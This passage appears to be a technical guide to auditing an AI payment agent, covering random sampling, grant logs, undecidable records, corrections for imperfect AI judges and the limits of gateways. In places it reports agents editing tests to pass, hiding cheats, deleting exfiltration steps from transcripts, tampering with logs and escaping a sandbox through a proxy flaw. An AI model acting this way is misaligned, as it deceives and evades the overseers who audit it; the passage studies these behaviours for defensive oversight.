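The rules checked for signs such as an edited test file or a value copied from a test into the program. They missed special cases that copied nothing recognisable, such as a line that returned 0 whenever one input was 0. The judge could recognise the purpose of such a line. It did just as well when it saw only the final report, because agents that were asked for a report disclosed their cheating in all 55 cases. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats. An auditor can't count on an agent that has something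 to hide to disclose it. The judge was also a copy of Sonnet 5.5.

The outside record contained some things the judge could not have learned from the finished work. In three runs, Sonnet changed a test so that it would pass, ran it, and restored the original in its next call. In a separate demonstration with scripted agents, one agent read a planted password, sent it out, and deleted both steps from its transcript. A simple keyword check of that transcript found nothing, but the signed log still contained both calls. When Ghosh gave Sonnet the same opportunity in 40 runs, it never altered its transcript, so the true rate of tampering on such tasks is probably below 9%.

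Several of Ghosh's predictions failed. He expected the rules to catch cheats that the judge missed, but in the first comparison the judge caught all 11 and the rules caught 1. He expected the rule about copied test values to catch at least 80% of new cheats, and it caught 45%. He also expected the judge to do much worse with only the final report and Sonnet to cheat more when it had the "private" tool, but neither prediction held. He reports all of these failures, which makes the positive results easier to trust.

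The study is narrow, however. It used short programming tasks and one company's models, tried only one wording of each notice, and measured the notices' effect on cheating mainly in Sonnet. Haiku received only the notice about an AI reviewer, and its cheats fell from 2 to 1. None of the tasks involved money or a person who stood to gain.

A company can tell the agent that it is audited, but it should put the same notice in every session. Suppose the company audited 20% of its sessions and told the agent "This session is recorded" only in those. With Sonnet's figures, the auditor would find cheating in 10% of the audited sessions, while the rate would be 37% in the rest and about 31% overall.

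## Check each selected action and calculate the result

The auditor has to check the 200 payments in the check-all group and the 299 she drew at random, 499 in total. Software has already searched the grant log and found, for each of the 12,000 payments, an earlier grant with the same account and amount. A person has to answer the remaining questions. The auditor takes them in a fixed order because a later answer means little if an earlier one is wrong. For example, a grant is irrelevant if the agent didn't make the payment.

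### Five questions about one payment

| Question | Record that answers it | Usual false match |
|---|---|---|
| Did the payment take place? | Bank statement | A debit of the same amount that belongs to another payment |
| Did this agent make it? | The login the bank recorded for the order; the model provider's stored calls | An order that a person or a script sent with the agent's login |
| Do the recipient, amount and content agree? | Bank statement, signed supply contract, and the invoice that arrived through the mail gateway | The right payee name on the wrong account |
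| Did a person approve a valid grant for those particulars beforehand? | Grant log and sign-in records | A click in the agent's chat window, or a grant that an earlier payment used up |
| What was the outcome? | Later entries on the bank statement; the supplier's ledger | An order that the bank accepted and later returned |

For the foundry's $18,400, she uses the bank's reference number to answer the first question. If the sample includes one of the 60 payments that software matched without a reference, she asks the bank for its own record of the order.

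The second question is harder because a login identifies a credential, not the person or program using it. As with the unmatched debits, the auditor looks for the request among the model provider's stored calls. The agent log is also some evidence here, since there is little reason for an agent system to log a payment it didn't make. If an employee made the payment, the claim doesn't cover it, and she checks another payment in its place. AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2021), the Australian edition of ISA 530, gives the example of replacing a cheque that the company properly cancelled. She takes the next number from the program that drew the sample so that she doesn't choose the replacement herself.

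For the third question, she compares the account number on the bank statement with the one in the signed contract, not the one in the supplier file. She also compares the amount with the invoice. For an email, she would compare the recipient and attachment hash that the gateway recorded with the grant.

A grant counts only if a signed-in person approved it, it names this account and this amount, and it was valid when the agent sent the order. She uses the time at which the bank received the order, because dates alone would make a grant from the afternoon of 2 March look valid for a payment the agent ordered that morning. She also marks each grant as used, so that one approval of $18,400 can't cover two payments.

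The outcome, such as the bank returning the money or the supplier never delivering, shows what harm a violation did but doesn't change whether the payment complied.

### Four emails

Zhao's invented case shows how these questions lead to different verdicts. The claim is that all of the agent's external emails with attachments in March met policy P-7, which requires a signed-in person to approve a matching grant before each email is sent. Grants the agent obtains on its own behalf don't count.

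Zhao starts with the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step but lets the agent email any domain, although the task involves only one outside lawyer. The configuration is useful for judging the design, but it isn't evidence of what the agent did in March because it doesn't record emails.

**tx-19 complied.** The agent log for 4 March lists grant g-5531. The authorization server's log shows that user alvarez approved that grant for the same recipient and the same hash. The mail gateway delivered the email four seconds later, with a matching hash. The signature on the grant is genuine, and the grant was valid at the time. The verdict is based on the server's entry for that grant and the gateway's delivery record, not on the agent log, because anyone who controls that log could type a grant number into it.

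**tx-23 broke the policy.** On 6 March, the agent emailed an attachment to a press address. The gateway recorded the delivery, and the agent's entry shows that the agent sent it. That entry contains a confirmation from the chat window under alvarez's account but no grant, and the server's log has no grant for this email either. If that log is complete for the whole period when somebody could have approved one, which may begin days before the email, no grant existed. This one email contradicts the claim about March, whatever the other records contain.

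P-7 requires a grant, and the agent system wrote the only record of alvarez clicking "confirm". The firm could object that alvarez did click and probably wanted the email to go out, which may be true and is consistent with the verdict. Zhao cites the September 2026 IETF draft on agent identity, which states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". An earlier IETF draft, *AI-Auth* (2026), would have systems use the user's delegated authority in each authorization decision and record it in the audit trail. Under either draft, the approval has to reach the system that issues permissions.

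**tx-31 is undecidable.** The agent log lists no grant for this email and lacks the identifier that would link the email to other records. The firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage, so the remaining records don't show whether Alvarez approved a grant during that hour or nobody did. A surviving copy of a signed grant could still settle the question, because the agent system can't forge the server's signature.

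**The fourth email is also undecidable, but here the auditor can't tell whether the agent sent it.** The gateway lists four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent log lists three. The log's signatures and hash chain are valid, but without an outside checkpoint they can't rule out a deleted entry. The server has no grant that matches the email, so the email violates P-7 if the agent sent it. But a person may have used the same account, and P-7 applies only to the agent. To identify the sender, the auditor needs another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the program that connected to it.

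Without tx-23, the auditor could not have decided whether the claim was true, because supporting it would have required matching every March delivery to a grant. Zhao proposes that the agent log the identifier on every email and that the gateway record which program sent it. The gateway could also check for a grant before delivering, which would have stopped tx-23.

### Why a missing record is not proof of a violation

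The auditor finds no grant for tx-23 or tx-31. Only tx-23 is a violation, because the server's log is complete for tx-23 but is missing the relevant hour for tx-31. The PCAOB likewise notes that in financial audits, a payment without evidence of approval may still have been properly authorised.

The auditor has to test whether the log is complete before she relies on a missing entry. If the server numbers its grants in sequence, she can look for gaps in the numbers. She can also compare the log with the monthly exports she already has.

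Zhao does not settle who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't show what happened. It would be unfair to accuse someone over a single email because a server lost its data. But if lost records never counted against the company, it could make any violation undecidable by deleting the log. The solution is to separate the verdict on each action from the calculation for the whole sample.

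### From findings to an upper limit

The deviation rate in the sample is the best single estimate of the rate among the 11,800 payments, but the true rate could be higher. The upper limit is the rate p at which a sample with this few deviations, or fewer, would occur only 5% of the time. With no deviations in 299 payments, p solves

(1 − p)²⁹⁹ = 0.05.

With one deviation, the auditor adds the probability of finding exactly one:

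(1 − p)²⁹⁹ + 299p(1 − p)²⁹⁸ = 0.05.

With seven deviations, she adds the probabilities of every result from zero to seven. A spreadsheet can solve the equation. For a quick check by hand, she can divide 3.0 by the sample size for zero deviations, 4.75 for one, or 13.15 for seven.

| Deviations in 299 | Rate in the sample | 95% upper limit | Equivalent among the 11,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | About 120 payments |
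| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | About 190 payments |
| 7 | 2.3% | 4.4% | About 520 payments |

After a single deviation, the sample no longer supports the 1% claim, even though its deviation rate is only 0.3%. In the PCAOB's example of 60 items and a 5% tolerable rate, two or more deviations are too many. The PCAOB doesn't address a single deviation, but the upper limit would be nearly 8%, which exceeds the tolerable rate.

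### Undecidable payments in the sample

In the example, 292 of the 299 payments comply and one breaks the policy. The other six are undecidable. Managers approve payments under $50,000 on a separate web page, and the identity team lost that page's sign-in records for 10 and 11 February when a server failed. The grant log contains grants for all six payments, but the auditor can't tell whether a manager or a script approved them. The managers say they approved the payments, and she finds no other record of the sign-ins.

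She counts all six undecidable payments as deviations when she calculates the limit. ISA 530 requires this when neither the planned check nor a suitable alternative is possible, and AUASB gives lost documents as an example. The PCAOB says auditors should ordinarily do the same. With the one other deviation, the total is seven, so she uses the row for seven and gets an upper limit of 4.4%.

The method works because the sample is random. She in effect measures the share of payments that the company can't show to be compliant. That share includes every deviation her checks can recognise and some payments that may have been fine, so an upper limit on it is also an upper limit on the deviation rate.

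Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, proved a similar result for election audits. Officials draw ballots from a list that gives the number of ballots in each container. Suppose the draw selects the 142nd ballot in a container that holds only 140. The officials count the missing ballot in whatever way most weakens the evidence for the reported winner. This keeps the risk of confirming a wrong winner within the stated limit. Officials need to do this only for missing ballots that the sample selects, but they also need an upper bound on the number of ballots cast.

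It would be unsafe for the auditor to drop the six payments with lost records or replace them with six that had full records. Dropping them would leave one deviation in 293 payments and a limit of 1.6%, and replacing them would give about the same limit. Both methods assume that payments with lost records are no worse than the rest, so a company could hide improper payments by losing their records.

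The six actions with lost records can weaken the company's claim, but she can't use them to show that it is false. Seven proven deviations in 299 would contradict the claim, because they would show with 95% confidence that the true rate was above 1%. With only one proven deviation, the sample neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Her report should give the one proven deviation and the six lost records separately, as well as the combined limit of 4.4%, so that readers can see how much of that limit comes from the lost records.

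### When the checks miss bad payments

So far the limits assume that the auditor recognises every deviation she examines. She may not, for instance if a forged letter persuades her that a fraudster's account belongs to the supplier. Suppose her checks catch a share s of bad payments and never condemn a good one. If the true deviation rate is r, she will find deviations at the rate s × r. Her upper limit applies to that product, so she divides it by s to get a limit on r. For checks that catch 80%, the results are

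1.0% / 0.8 = 1.25%  
1.6% / 0.8 = 2.0%  
4.4% / 0.8 = 5.5%.

Even a clean sample of 299 would then fail to support the 1% claim, and she would have needed to plan to sample about a quarter more payments. Weaker checks raise the limit much further. The fixed rules in Ghosh's cheating study caught 27 of 55 cheats, so using them would roughly double the limit.

The simple division works only if there are no false alarms. A person who confirms each deviation by hand can remove most of them. If the auditor uses an AI reviewer's raw flags instead, she also has to allow for the share g of good payments that it flags wrongly. The share of all payments it flags is then

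f = s × r + g × (1 − r),

and solving for r gives

r = (f − g) / (s − g).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. If a reviewer catches 80% of bad payments, wrongly flags 5% of good ones and flags 7% overall, the estimated deviation rate is (0.07 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 2.7%.

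The correction becomes unstable when s and g are close together (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). If the reviewer caught 10% of bad payments and flagged 5% of good ones, a change of one percentage point in f would move the estimate by 20 points.

The auditor also has to estimate s and g. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from a separate set of items whose correct labels are known. The auditor could plant 50 bad payments among copies of real ones and give them all to a colleague who doesn't know which are which. If the colleague caught 40 of the bad payments, the estimate of s would be 80%, but with so few tests the true figure could be as low as about 68%. Dividing the upper limit of 1.6% by 0.68 raises it to about 2.4%. Either the original upper limit or the estimate of s could be wrong, so the combined confidence is only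 guaranteed to be at least 90%.

The planted payments must also resemble the real deviations, because a reviewer who catches every wrong amount may still miss every forged letter. Even a representative test leaves uncertainty. For example, *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) compared two test conditions using an automatic scorer of AI answers. Correcting for the scorer's errors reduced the difference between the conditions from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points. With uncertainty about the scorer's error rates included, the difference could range from −14.6 to +19.7 points.

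No correction can produce a useful estimate from a check that never reports a defect. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automated quality gate failed none of 100 test conversations, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects in them. Dividing zero by any value of s still gives zero. An upper limit doesn't help either, because the gate caught none of the 23 defects, so its true s may be close to zero.

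The AI judge behind the gate had recorded many such problems, writing notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described faults in order confirmation or cart contents, and the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its form had no better category. None of the notes could trigger a failure at the gate, which responded only to crashes and a few fixed tests. An auditor who relies on software should therefore plant a known violation and follow it through to the final count.

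People also miss errors. When Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently label 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect. The study covers one agent and deliberately included many difficult conversations, so its rates don't carry over to payments. But the missed defects are a reason to have a second person recheck some of the payments the auditor passed.

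It is safer to use AI scores to choose which actions to check. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses them to decide which transactions an auditor examines first, while the auditor's findings determine the result. In the paper's simulations, good scores reduced the number of checks. Poor scores don't invalidate the conclusion, and the method adapts to ignore them.

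### Combining the two groups

All 200 payments in the check-all group comply. The auditor knows this group's deviation rate exactly, apart from errors in her checks, so she adds no margin for sampling. For the other 11,800 payments, the limit of 4.4% is about 520 deviations. The limit for all 12,000 payments is therefore also about 520 deviations, or 4.3%.

She must not put all 499 payments into one calculation, because she chose 200 of them for their size, not at random. If the sample had contained one deviation and no undecidable payments, the correct limit for the smaller payments would have been 1.6%. Calculating with one deviation in 499 would have given a limit of 0.95%, which would have appeared to support the 1% claim.

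The PCAOB applies the same approach to dollar amounts. In its example, an auditor who checks every twentieth item on a list and finds $3,000 of errors projects $60,000 of errors for the whole list. The auditor then adds any errors from items that were all checked rather than sampled, without scaling them up.

### When to extend the sample

If a sample fails to support a claim, AUASB suggests asking management to investigate the errors, extending the sample, or testing a different control. Extending the sample is worthwhile when the auditor suspects it was unrepresentative by chance and more checks could show whether it was.

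In the example, the grant log shows that managers approved 240 of the 11,800 payments, or 2%, during the two days without sign-in records. A larger sample would include about the same share of these payments. Even if she checked every payment, she couldn't show that fewer than 2% broke the policy. Leaving out the two days wouldn't help at this sample size, because one deviation in the other 293 payments still gives a limit of 1.6%. The company would have to recover the records, or keep better ones and make the claim again next quarter.

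If more checks could help, the auditor needs a rule for adding them that she chose in advance, because each unplanned look at the results gives a company with too many bad payments another chance to pass.

Shekhar and colleagues solve this with a confidence sequence, a series of limits that remain valid however often the auditor looks. They build it from an imaginary betting game. A simplified version for the 1% claim works like this. The auditor starts with $1 and bets against the possibility that 1% or more of the payments are bad. She expects a true rate of about 0.2%. Each payment that complies multiplies her money by 0.998 / 0.99, or about 1.008, and each deviation multiplies it by 0.002 / 0.01, or 0.2. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

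0.99 × (0.998 / 0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1,

so the game is fair. If the rate is higher, she loses on average. In a fair or losing game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in twenty, however long she plays. If she does reach $20, she can stop and state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

| Deviations found so far | Payments she must check before she can stop | Nearest fixed plan |
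|---|---|---|
| 0 | 373 | 299 |
| 1 | 574 | 473 |

Each further deviation adds about 200 payments. This flexibility requires a larger sample than a fixed plan would, even when the auditor finds no deviations. The table assumes that the auditor returns each payment to the list after drawing it, while Shekhar and colleagues' method accounts for the shrinking list and can weight payments by value. *RiLACS* (2021) applies confidence sequences to elections, so officials can keep sampling ballots for extra assurance without raising the risk of confirming a wrong result.

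### One grave deviation

The calculation gives the one payment that broke the policy no more weight than any of the six with lost records. That payment sent $4,300 to an account that isn't in the supplier's contract, and the supplier confirms that the account isn't theirs. A fraudster had emailed new bank details, the agent had put them in the supplier file, and a manager had approved the payment without noticing.

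A finding like this matters whatever the rate. The sample would have had only a 2.5% chance of including this payment if it were the only one of its kind among the 11,800, so there may be others. The auditor searches all 12,000 payments for others to the same account and finds two, of $3,900 and $6,100, bringing the total loss to $14,300. She then looks for other suppliers whose details changed after an email.

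The company may argue that the fraud was a one-off and ask her to leave it out of the rate. ISA 530 allows this only in "extremely rare circumstances". The auditor must do further work and be highly certain that the rest of the population is unaffected. She cannot leave this fraud out because two more payments went to the same account.

The cause of a wrong action matters as much as the amount. The PCAOB says that an intentional violation ordinarily requires the auditor to think more broadly about its implications than an error does. If the agent accepts new bank details from any email, the next fraudster could redirect a much larger payment. Before the audit is finished, the company should stop the agent from changing supplier accounts, even if the final rate turns out to be low.

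### The report

The auditor's conclusion has to let a reader see what she examined, who wrote the evidence and what is missing. It could read as follows:

> From 1 January to 31 March, the agent made 12,000 supplier payments, worth $60 million, that appear in both the agent log and the bank statement. The auditor tested them against version 2 of the payment policy, using signed supplier contracts, a bank statement obtained directly from the bank, and the grant log and sign-in records from the company's identity team. All 200 payments in the check-all group complied. Of 299 payments drawn at random from the other 11,800, 292 complied, one broke the policy, and six could not be judged because the identity team lost the sign-in records for 10 and 11 February. If all seven are counted as deviations, the deviation rate among the 11,800 could be as high as 4.4%, at 95% confidence. That limit assumes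 the checks recognised every deviation they could test for. If they caught only 80%, the limit would be 5.5%. The evidence therefore neither supports nor contradicts the company's claim that the rate is no more than 1%. The payment that broke the policy went to a fraudster's account, and a search of all 12,000 payments found two more to that account, for a total of $14,300. These figures exclude 13 bank debits with no entry in the agent log, including one of $9,750 on 11 March, and 6 log entries with no debit. The auditor reports separately on these 19 items and on the loss of the sign-in records.

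## What matching records cannot establish

Suppose the company fixes its record-keeping, and this time the auditor checks every payment for the next quarter. Each debit on the bank statement has an entry in the agent log and a valid grant, and the log has no extra entries. She still can't conclude from these records alone that every payment the agent made from April to June had a grant.

### Two histories with the same records

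The two possible histories of one month described earlier showed why the agent log is not enough on its own. Zhao's argument applies to any set of records, including external ones. Here are two possible histories of the quarter.

| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Payments from the account she audits | All have grants | The same payments, all with grants |
| Payments with a company card she doesn't know about | None | One, for $2,700, without a grant |
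| Agent log, bank statement and grant log | No trace of a card payment | Identical to those in history A |
| "Every payment the agent made had a grant" | True | False |

A rule is any procedure that a person or program uses to turn records into a verdict. It is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. Histories A and B have identical records, so a rule must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in B and "contradicted" would be wrong in A, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

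The auditor draws from the same list in both histories, so she is equally likely to support the claim whether it is true or false. Reading the records more carefully or accepting some sampling error doesn't change this.

The argument can be put more generally. Let W(R) be all the histories that could have produced the records R. A sound rule can return:

- **supported**, only if the claim is true in every history in W(R)
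- **contradicted**, only if the claim is false in every history in W(R)
- **undecidable** in all other cases

The auditor can make progress only by getting a record, such as the card statement, that removes histories from W(R). Until then, she should report "undecidable" separately from "supported". *Operational Identity* (2026), a paper on auditing how software decides that two things are the same, warns that combining the two would let a system nobody can examine pass as compliant.

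### Why a claim is easier to refute than to support

The auditor needs only one payment without a grant to refute the claim. If the card statement shows that the agent paid $2,700 and the complete grant log has no grant for it, the claim is false no matter what other records are missing.

To support the claim, she has to rule out every possible violation. She can do this only if any payment without a grant would have changed at least one record she holds. Zhao proves that no sound rule can support the claim if a violating action could always be added without changing the external records.

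The same reasoning applies to approvals. If the grant log named the foundry but not the amount, the records would be the same whether a manager approved $18,400 or approved $1,840 and the agent paid ten times as much.

### What the proof assumes

Zhao assumes that external writers are accurate and that the agent system can't alter their records and may omit actions but never invents them. These assumptions make the auditor's job easier. Without them, more histories are possible, so a claim that was undecidable stays undecidable, but the refutation becomes weaker.

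Suppose the authorization server silently loses one grant in 10,000. Even if managers approved all of the agent's 12,000 payments, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one had no grant on record. A single missing grant would therefore be weak evidence of a violation, and the auditor would need other evidence, such as a gap in the grant numbers. Ten missing grants would still be strong evidence of violations, because the fault would be expected to lose only one or two.

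The assumption about invented entries matters most when a policy requires the agent to do something. If the agent must screen each new supplier against a sanctions list, a false entry reading "screened, no match" hides a violation, so the auditor needs the screening service's own record. Agents sometimes try to falsify evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion spent days trying to make the scoring software accept cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs.

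### Actions and effects that nobody records

A payment on the company card, for example, passes no recorded point. The best remedy is to reduce the number of routes. The company can give the agent one account and one credential, cancel its other means of payment, and have the bank confirm the list. The auditor should name any route she couldn't cover.

Agents can use routes that nobody planned. In the Hugging Face case, roughly 1,200 agents ran in separate sandboxes (closed computing environments) but used an unsanctioned message board. An audit limited to approved channels would have missed the board.

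In *PeerReview*, Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) describe a similar limit in a system where networked computers check each other's logs. The system detects a fault only after the fault affects a message that a correctly working computer receives. They argue that a fault no such computer can observe has little practical relevance. That argument is reasonable for a network whose members only need each other to behave correctly, but it is less convincing for an agent that acts on the outside world, because the person it harms may keep no records and have no part in the audit.

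Other actions pass through a known channel, but nobody outside the agent system logs their effect. Suppose the agent is negotiating with the foundry by chat and mentions what a rival charges for castings. No money or file moves, and the foundry has no reason to report the disclosure. The company can hold such conversations on a platform run by another team, which keeps its own copy of them where the law allows. The auditor can also check which files the agent opened. If the agent never had access to the rival's prices, it couldn't have disclosed them, but if it had access, the file log won't show what it said.

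### Who acted

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's *The Fault Detection Problem* gives an example of a fault that is certain but can't be traced. Two computers each send a number from 1 to 10 to a third, which adds them and sends the total to a fourth. The fourth receives 23. A correct total can't exceed 20, so at least one of the other three is faulty. But the fourth can't tell whether a sender sent a number above 10 or the third computer added wrongly.

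A shared account creates the same problem. If the agent and three clerks use one login to edit the supplier file, the log shows that someone using that login changed the foundry's bank details, but not which of the four. The remedy is to give each person and each agent a separate credential, keep the agent's where staff can't read it, and record which program connected. This works only for future actions, and a thief who copies a credential can still act under its owner's name.

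### External writers who err, collude or copy

*PeerReview* also gives the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Its log would be intact and its signature valid, and only another station or a satellite image would expose the error.

Honest organisations make mistakes too. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face later corrected its account of how long the intrusion lasted, which datasets it involved and which outside parties had a role. An unknown party had set up test software and labelled it "CyberGym", so the label was poor evidence of who ran it. An auditor who relies on an outsider's report should check for later corrections before finishing the audit.

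Collusion is harder to detect. Suppose the foundry bills for castings it never delivers, and a warehouse employee signs for them. The invoice, the delivery note, the bank statement and the foundry's ledger all match. The auditor could ask the haulage firm for its delivery record or have someone count the castings, since neither check relies on the foundry or the employee.

Records may also agree because they draw on the same data. For example, a bank may copy the payee name from the agent's payment order. Shi and DiFranzo make a similar point about human reviewers, who may inherit an agent's blind spots if they see only its summary. The auditor should therefore count independent observations instead of documents.

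### Rules about meaning

Software can check a rule such as "this tool requires prior approval" from recorded fields. *Auditable Agents* (2026), the framework that Zhao's work extends, calls such rules structural policies. A rule against disclosing identifying information is harder to check because it depends on what a message reveals. An email might omit a patient's name but mention their village, job and rare illness, and no field in a mail log shows whether those details identify the patient.

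Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, estimated how much of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, software could check. They translated its 84 clauses on sending health information into formal logic. Software could settle every condition in 17 clauses and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. The remaining clauses needed more human input, for example on whether a hospital believed that a death was suspicious. Their program checks what it can and returns the other conditions for people to judge. An auditor can divide the work the same way, have two people judge those conditions separately, and report how often they disagreed.

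Checking that an action followed a rule also doesn't establish that it served the rule's purpose. In a storage-sharing network described by Haeberlen and colleagues, members choose how much space to contribute. Someone who contributes none is freeloading but breaks no rule until the network sets a minimum. Likewise, if the company's policy doesn't mention whether goods were needed, an approved payment for useless castings complies. Better records won't make that payment a violation, so the company has to change the policy.

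### What the approver understood

The records show that the manager who approved the $4,300 payment to a fraudster signed in and approved a grant, but not whether the manager compared the account number with the contract. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant approval requests can lead to habit, fatigue and superficial consent. Zhao suggests asking for one approval of a clearly limited batch instead of one for every action.

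The company can also save what the approval page displayed. If the page showed the new account number but not the old one, the manager had little chance of noticing the change. Planting false requests, as Hsu and colleagues suggest, would show how often managers catch such errors. Neither method would show what this manager was thinking when approving this payment.

### Why the agent acted

The same action can serve different purposes. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) gives the example of a hospital physician who sends a patient's record to his private practice, which offers a special analysis of X-rays. He may want a diagnosis or the fee, and an auditor who sees only his actions can never be sure which.

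But she can sometimes rule out a purpose. If he sent the record before taking the X-ray, the practice had nothing to analyse, so he wasn't seeking a diagnosis. To make this test systematic, Tschantz and colleagues compute the plans that would best achieve the permitted purpose. If none includes the action, the auditor can reject that purpose. The method assumes the person plans rationally, which limits its use for AI agents. An agent that misreads an invoice may do something no good plan would include while still trying to pay the right supplier.

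Hugging Face's records of the intrusion were compatible with two explanations of the agents' motive, so they could not establish which was correct. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers that would help them pass a test. By August, Wijk and colleagues had examined the agents' transcripts and, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, concluded that the agents wanted to understand how the test's scorer worked.

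The best remedy is to record the agent's reasoning as it acts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log how an agent divides up a goal, which plans it rejects and how retrieved information affects its decisions, and advises companies that deploy agents to protect these logs against tampering. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) explains why timing matters with an example from US law, where courts judge a government agency by the reasons it gave when it acted and distrust reasons it supplies later.

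But a reasoning log is the agent system's own account. In Brandes' tests of a format for recording decisions, a false record could pass every automatic check. The auditor can compare the log with external records: if the agent wrote that it was paying an overdue invoice and the mail gateway shows no such invoice, something is wrong. Finding the invoice would make the stated reason plausible but wouldn't prove it.

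### Who is legally responsible

The $4,300 was lost because the fraudster lied, the operators let the agent edit supplier accounts, and the manager approved the payment. An audit can establish much of this sequence, but contracts and the law determine who must bear the loss. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the company's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but The Record noted that the incident was still likely to raise questions about liability.

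Companies can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in advance who pays for which failures and who must preserve the evidence. Someone also needs the authority to act on what the auditor finds. Shi and DiFranzo describe accountability as a procedure in which a body can question those involved, judge their conduct and require a correction. In their view, a log can be evidence in that procedure but can't replace it.

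### Why a clean quarter does not carry over

Every payment on the April-to-June list could have been drawn, so a random sample supports a conclusion about the ones the auditor didn't check. July payments weren't on the list, so to apply the result to them, she has to argue that the agent and its circumstances are still similar enough.

A new model can make errors that the old one didn't, and it can also affect how complete the records are. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent lost tool calls when a model sent several in one reply, so a harness that keeps complete logs with one model may lose calls with another. A new tool might let the agent act in ways that no external record covers, and a new task may involve rules that nobody has tested.

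Good performance on earlier tests may not carry over either. Zhao examines CatchBench, a benchmark for methods that detect agents with more permissions than they need. Methods are scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. One method scored 0.654 overall, but its scores on the six data sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. On one source, a rule that used only the order of declarations scored 1.000, so a high score there reflected how the data had been put together.

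The evidence needed to rely on an earlier audit depends on what has changed.

- **No known change:** the company shows that the model version, tool definitions and approval steps match those the auditor examined. The earlier result is then relevant, though suppliers and fraudsters may have changed.
- **New model:** the company reruns past invoices, including some with known faults, in a copy of the system that can't move money. The auditor then draws a new sample of live payments.
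- **New tool:** the company makes test payments through it, and the auditor checks that each one appears in every record she relies on.
- **New task:** the company and the auditor agree on a new claim and a new test of consequence before she samples anything.

The first month with a new model would include about 3,900 smaller supplier payments. A clean random sample of about 290 would support the 1% claim for that month. The company could keep the agent's payment limit low until the auditor finishes.

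Matching records don't show what the agent would do in circumstances that haven't arisen. The Decoder reports that METR wants incident investigations to ask whether an agent would have behaved worse under other conditions, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. Investigators can't answer either question from payment records. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

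### What a gateway would change

Some of these gaps would narrow if every action had to pass through a gateway that the agent system didn't control. Suppose another firm runs the gateway and alone holds the credential for the company's bank account. The gateway identifies the agent that sends each order, checks for a matching grant, logs the order and only then forwards it. No payment could go unlogged, and the auditor would know which agent sent each order. History B could no longer occur, so the records could support the claim that every payment had a grant.

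This is a strong argument for gateways, but the company would first have to show several things about its own:

- The agent has no other way to pay. The bank has to confirm every account, card and credential.
- The gateway stops forwarding orders if it can't log them.
- The agent's operators can't alter the log, switch it off or change the rules.
- Each agent and each person has a separate credential for the gateway.
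- The gateway withstands attack, including by the agent.

The last condition is hard to meet. According to The Record, OpenAI's agents escaped their closed test environment by exploiting a flaw in a proxy for downloading software packages. The proxy was itself a controlled point of passage.

"No action can bypass the gateway" is a claim about every possible action, so one bank debit without a gateway entry would disprove it. A year of matching statements and failed break-in attempts would make it credible without proving it, so the auditor should keep comparing the gateway log with the bank statement.

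A gateway also can't determine whether an approval was sensible. It would have forwarded the $4,300 to the fraudster, because a manager had approved a grant for that account and amount.
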